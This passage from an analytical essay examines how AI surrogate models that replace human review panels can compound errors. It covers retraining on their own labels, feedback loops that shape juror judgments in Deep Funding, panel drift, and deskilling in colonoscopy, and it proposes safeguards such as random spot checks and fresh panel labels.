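In the best-known attempt to get around this problem, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions using records of more than 750,000 arrests in New York City (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018). A judge decides whether each defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Those who go home may fail to appear in court, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared.

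Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes. They had an algorithm choose which of these people to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, then compared the results. The algorithm did better. A separate simulation, which had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, suggested that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. ("Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear.)

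The comparison with stricter judges can test the effect of jailing people whom some judge released, but not the effect of releasing people whom every judge would jail. It also needs many judges with different standards. An institution that replaces 200 reviewers with one surrogate loses this variety, because every application faces the same cut-off.

An institution can recover some of the missing outcome data by accepting a few rejected applications at random. A funder that makes 100 grants a year could award five of them by lottery among the projects its surrogate rejected. After four years it would have 20 results. If ten of those projects succeeded when the surrogate had given each a 20% chance, that would be strong evidence that the surrogate had underestimated them. A court would find it hard to justify releasing defendants at random to learn what they would do.

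Having the panel read a random sample of rejected applications is cheaper, but it only shows whether the panel agrees with the rejections, not whether the projects would have worked.

### Retraining on the surrogate's own labels

Developers may be tempted to train each new version of the surrogate on the previous version's decisions, because those are free and panel decisions cost money. The "la Caixa" Foundation plans to do something similar with the applications its models helped to remove.

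Suppose a surrogate is too hard on small universities. Let e be its bias, in percentage points: how much more often it rejects their applications than the panel would. When the funder trains the next version, a share f of the labels comes fresh from the panel and the old surrogate supplies the rest. Suppose each round of training also adds 2 points of new bias. Then

e(next) = (1 − f)·e + 2

Even rounding can introduce new bias. If the panel would reject a certain kind of application 60% of the time and the surrogate always rejects it, the next version learns from records in which the rejection rate is 100%.

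The bias settles when e(next) equals e, which happens at e = 2/f. If f = 0.1, it settles at 20 points. If f = 0, it instead grows by 2 points every round until the surrogate rejects every small university.

| Labels for each new version | Bias after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All from the last surrogate (f = 0) | 10 | 20 | 40 | No limit |
| 10% fresh from the panel | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
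| 25% fresh | 6.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 50% fresh | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| None fresh, all earlier labels kept | 4.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 | No limit, but slow growth |

In the last row, the funder keeps the panel's original decisions and adds an equal number from each new surrogate. The bias after t rounds is then 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which is only about 10 points after 100 rounds.

This is a very simple model. Real training won't add exactly 2 points each time, and some of the biases may cancel out. Fresh labels will help as much as they do in the table only if they cover a random sample of cases and the surrogate hasn't influenced them.

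Errors also grow when models learn from other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on real text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original text in every round.

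In their main experiment, each generation's output replaced the text before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if the data accumulate instead. They proved that in linear regression, squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round level if the data accumulate. By round t the newest batch is 1/t of the data, so its noise adds 1/t² times the first-round error, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

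The bias in the table's last row has no such limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Keeping old data protects better against random errors, which partly cancel across rounds, than against a bias that always points the same way.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) shows that if data accumulate and certain technical conditions hold, a much wider class of models than earlier work covered can avoid collapse, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those conditions, a model can collapse very quickly even if all the original data stay in the training set. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) finds that filtering each round's output with an outside checker helps at first, but in the long run the model converges on the checker's judgments, including its mistakes. That is roughly what a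 funder wants if the panel does the checking, but if another model does it, the funder's model ends up copying that model instead of the panel.

Training on a model's own output isn't harmful in itself. The agents in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* learn entirely from their own runs, and developers now use the technique in training some large models. But a stronger model scores every word or word fragment the agent produces. In the formula, f is 1, because all the judgments are fresh even though the agent wrote all the text.

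### The loop in Deep Funding

Deep Funding's unusually open records show how a surrogate can influence its own panel. The GG24 round had 201 new applicants, and the winning model from the trial picked 80 of them, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers then removed projects that had no recent activity or described themselves as apps, which left 53. The jurors never saw the 121 applicants the model had turned down, so their answers can't show whether it was wrong to reject any of them. The same model also set the market's opening prices.

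The jurors were also given a language model's summary of each project, as Niemerg explains in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The prompt for that model included the project's position in a ranking by David Gasquez and four examples of how the wording should vary with rank. For each pair, jurors also saw which project an AI model would choose, by what ratio, and why. That model's prompt included the answer implied by the same ranking and an instruction to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. Both the summary and the suggestion therefore depended heavily on one ranking, though a juror might reasonably take them for two separate opinions.

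For dependencies, the app showed a project's maintainers a table of weights filled in by AI, and the maintainers changed the ones they disagreed with. The organisers used the same kind of AI weights as opening prices in the dependency markets. Niemerg says the AI model and the jurors' tool reinforce each other, which he considers an advantage.

One contestant explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors probably edit only a few of the pre-filled values, so the best prediction of the jury starts from those values. Another trained a model to predict the difference between the pre-filled weights and the jurors' final ones. The AI's ranking of the dependencies still accounted for 60% of that model's feature importance, a measure of how much a model relies on each input, and other inputs taken from the AI weights brought the total to 77%. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*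 also includes two entries in the contest for the core projects that were made by adjusting the organisers' baseline weights.

If the AI gives a library half the weight it deserves and the maintainers don't notice, the jury's answers will repeat the mistake, and contestants will score better if their models repeat it too. If the organisers again use the winning model to choose applicants and set prices, as they did after the trial, the next round will start from the same mistake. By then the jury, the market and the winning model might all agree, largely because they started from the same numbers.

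The organisers had good reasons for doing it this way. Nobody knows all 98 projects well. In the first version of the app, maintainers had to compare vital libraries with formatting tools in long lists of mostly irrelevant dependencies, and that part of the jury process largely failed. The markets needed opening prices for thousands of dependencies, and collecting those from people would have meant doing the jury's whole job before it started. Reasonable opening prices also reduce losses for whoever supplies the market's money, and they give passable results if few people trade. The suggestions were partly meant to curb the wild ratios jurors had given in the trial. Niemerg says he wanted to show jurors one informed view they could challenge. He invited other model builders to supply more, but none did.

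Jurors liked the result. One called the summaries "the BEST part of the app", and several judged projects that they might otherwise have skipped.

There is also some evidence that the jurors didn't simply accept the AI's numbers. For the three projects with published jury weights, the first contestant found that the unedited AI weights had a total error of 1.037. If that is the sum over all three, the jurors had moved about 17% of a typical project's weight to different dependencies. In one session, a maintainer argued for giving a library much more weight because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about. A maintainer can also check most of the money by reviewing only the top three dependencies, which hold between 54% and 96% of the weight in the three published projects.

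Nobody knows what the jurors would have said without the suggestions, though. The organisers could find out by having a random half of the jurors answer before seeing any suggestions. They could also check how much jurors disagreed in the 628 published comparisons from the trial, whose app made no suggestions. If jurors now disagree with one another much less than they did then, better summaries may have helped them, or they may all be relying on the same suggestions.

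### When the panel changes

Even if a surrogate is never retrained, it can agree with its panel less over time because the panel changes. Members leave, treatments improve, and a funder may start to give climate research higher priority. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a committee on 92% of yes-or-no decisions, and over three years the committee changes its mind about 9% of cases, equally often whether or not the surrogate had agreed with it. Agreement falls to 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09, or about 84%.

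Keeping old labels slows the growth of bias from retraining, but it also trains the surrogate on opinions the panel no longer holds.

Errors can also appear to shrink over time. If panel members start to follow the surrogate's suggestions, they agree with it more often, even as the panel stops giving an independent opinion.

A panel that decides fewer cases may also lose some of its skill. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*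 compares the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

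No group of doctors carried on without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the extra work, which arose because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be partly regression to the mean.

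The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had unaided a few months earlier. This second fall could be chance, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain both falls. A loss of unaided skill most directly explains only the first.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error still includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trials also measured different things, because the Norwegian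 doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the AI is gone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Longer exposure may matter more. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

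Less practice isn't always a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs for when the AI is missing or wrong. A committee with a surrogate needs those skills, because its spot checks are only as good as its members' unaided judgment. Its members may also get much less practice than the Polish doctors, who still carried out every examination themselves.

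### Ways to stop errors accumulating

The most useful safeguard is for the panel to keep deciding a random sample of cases without seeing the surrogate's output. These decisions can be used to check the surrogate's accuracy, they provide training labels it hasn't influenced, and they keep the members in practice. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. It is still unclear whether such practice preserves skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says in the article that Scientific American reprinted that there is no established solution yet.

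A fixed share of fresh labels limits the bias from retraining. If each round adds 2 points, keeping the total below 5 requires at least 40% of the labels to be fresh. The committee doesn't have to decide 40% of its cases, because f is a share of the training set, not of the caseload. If it makes 400 new decisions, it can keep the fresh share at 40% or higher by adding no more than 600 of the surrogate's own labels. Adding none would remove this loop but leave a smaller training set, and so more random error. The fresh labels should come from cases the institution is receiving now, for the same reason that DAgger collects expert labels for the situations the surrogate has reached.

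An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether to keep using a surrogate, which would otherwise probably stay in use until it made an embarrassing mistake. If the committee changes its mind about 3% of cases a year, the surrogate's agreement with it falls from 92% to about 87% in two years. A funder that won't accept less than 87% should therefore stop using the surrogate after two years unless new spot checks support keeping it.

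Institutions can also test for drift directly. The cheapest test compares this year's applications with those in the training data, for example by length, field or type of applicant. It needs no panel decisions, but it can't detect a change in the panel's opinions. Tracking how often the model agrees with the panel each year can reveal such a change, but only slowly. With 400 spot checks a year, the margin of error on the difference between two years is about 4 points, so a fall of 2.5 points could easily go unnoticed.

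In a more sensitive test, the panel decides old cases again without seeing its earlier decisions. Suppose it repeats 400 cases and changes its answer on 80. If the members are merely inconsistent, about as many decisions should change from yes to no as from no to yes. If the changes split 50 to 30, that would suggest the panel's standards have changed, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

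Old versions of the surrogate are also worth keeping. A funder can run the first and latest versions on the same 10,000 applications at almost no cost and send the panel a sample of the cases where they disagree. If the panel mostly sides with the first version, retraining has probably introduced errors. If it mostly sides with the latest, the surrogate has improved or kept up with changes in the panel's judgment. The funder should still check some cases where the versions agree, because both may make the same mistake.
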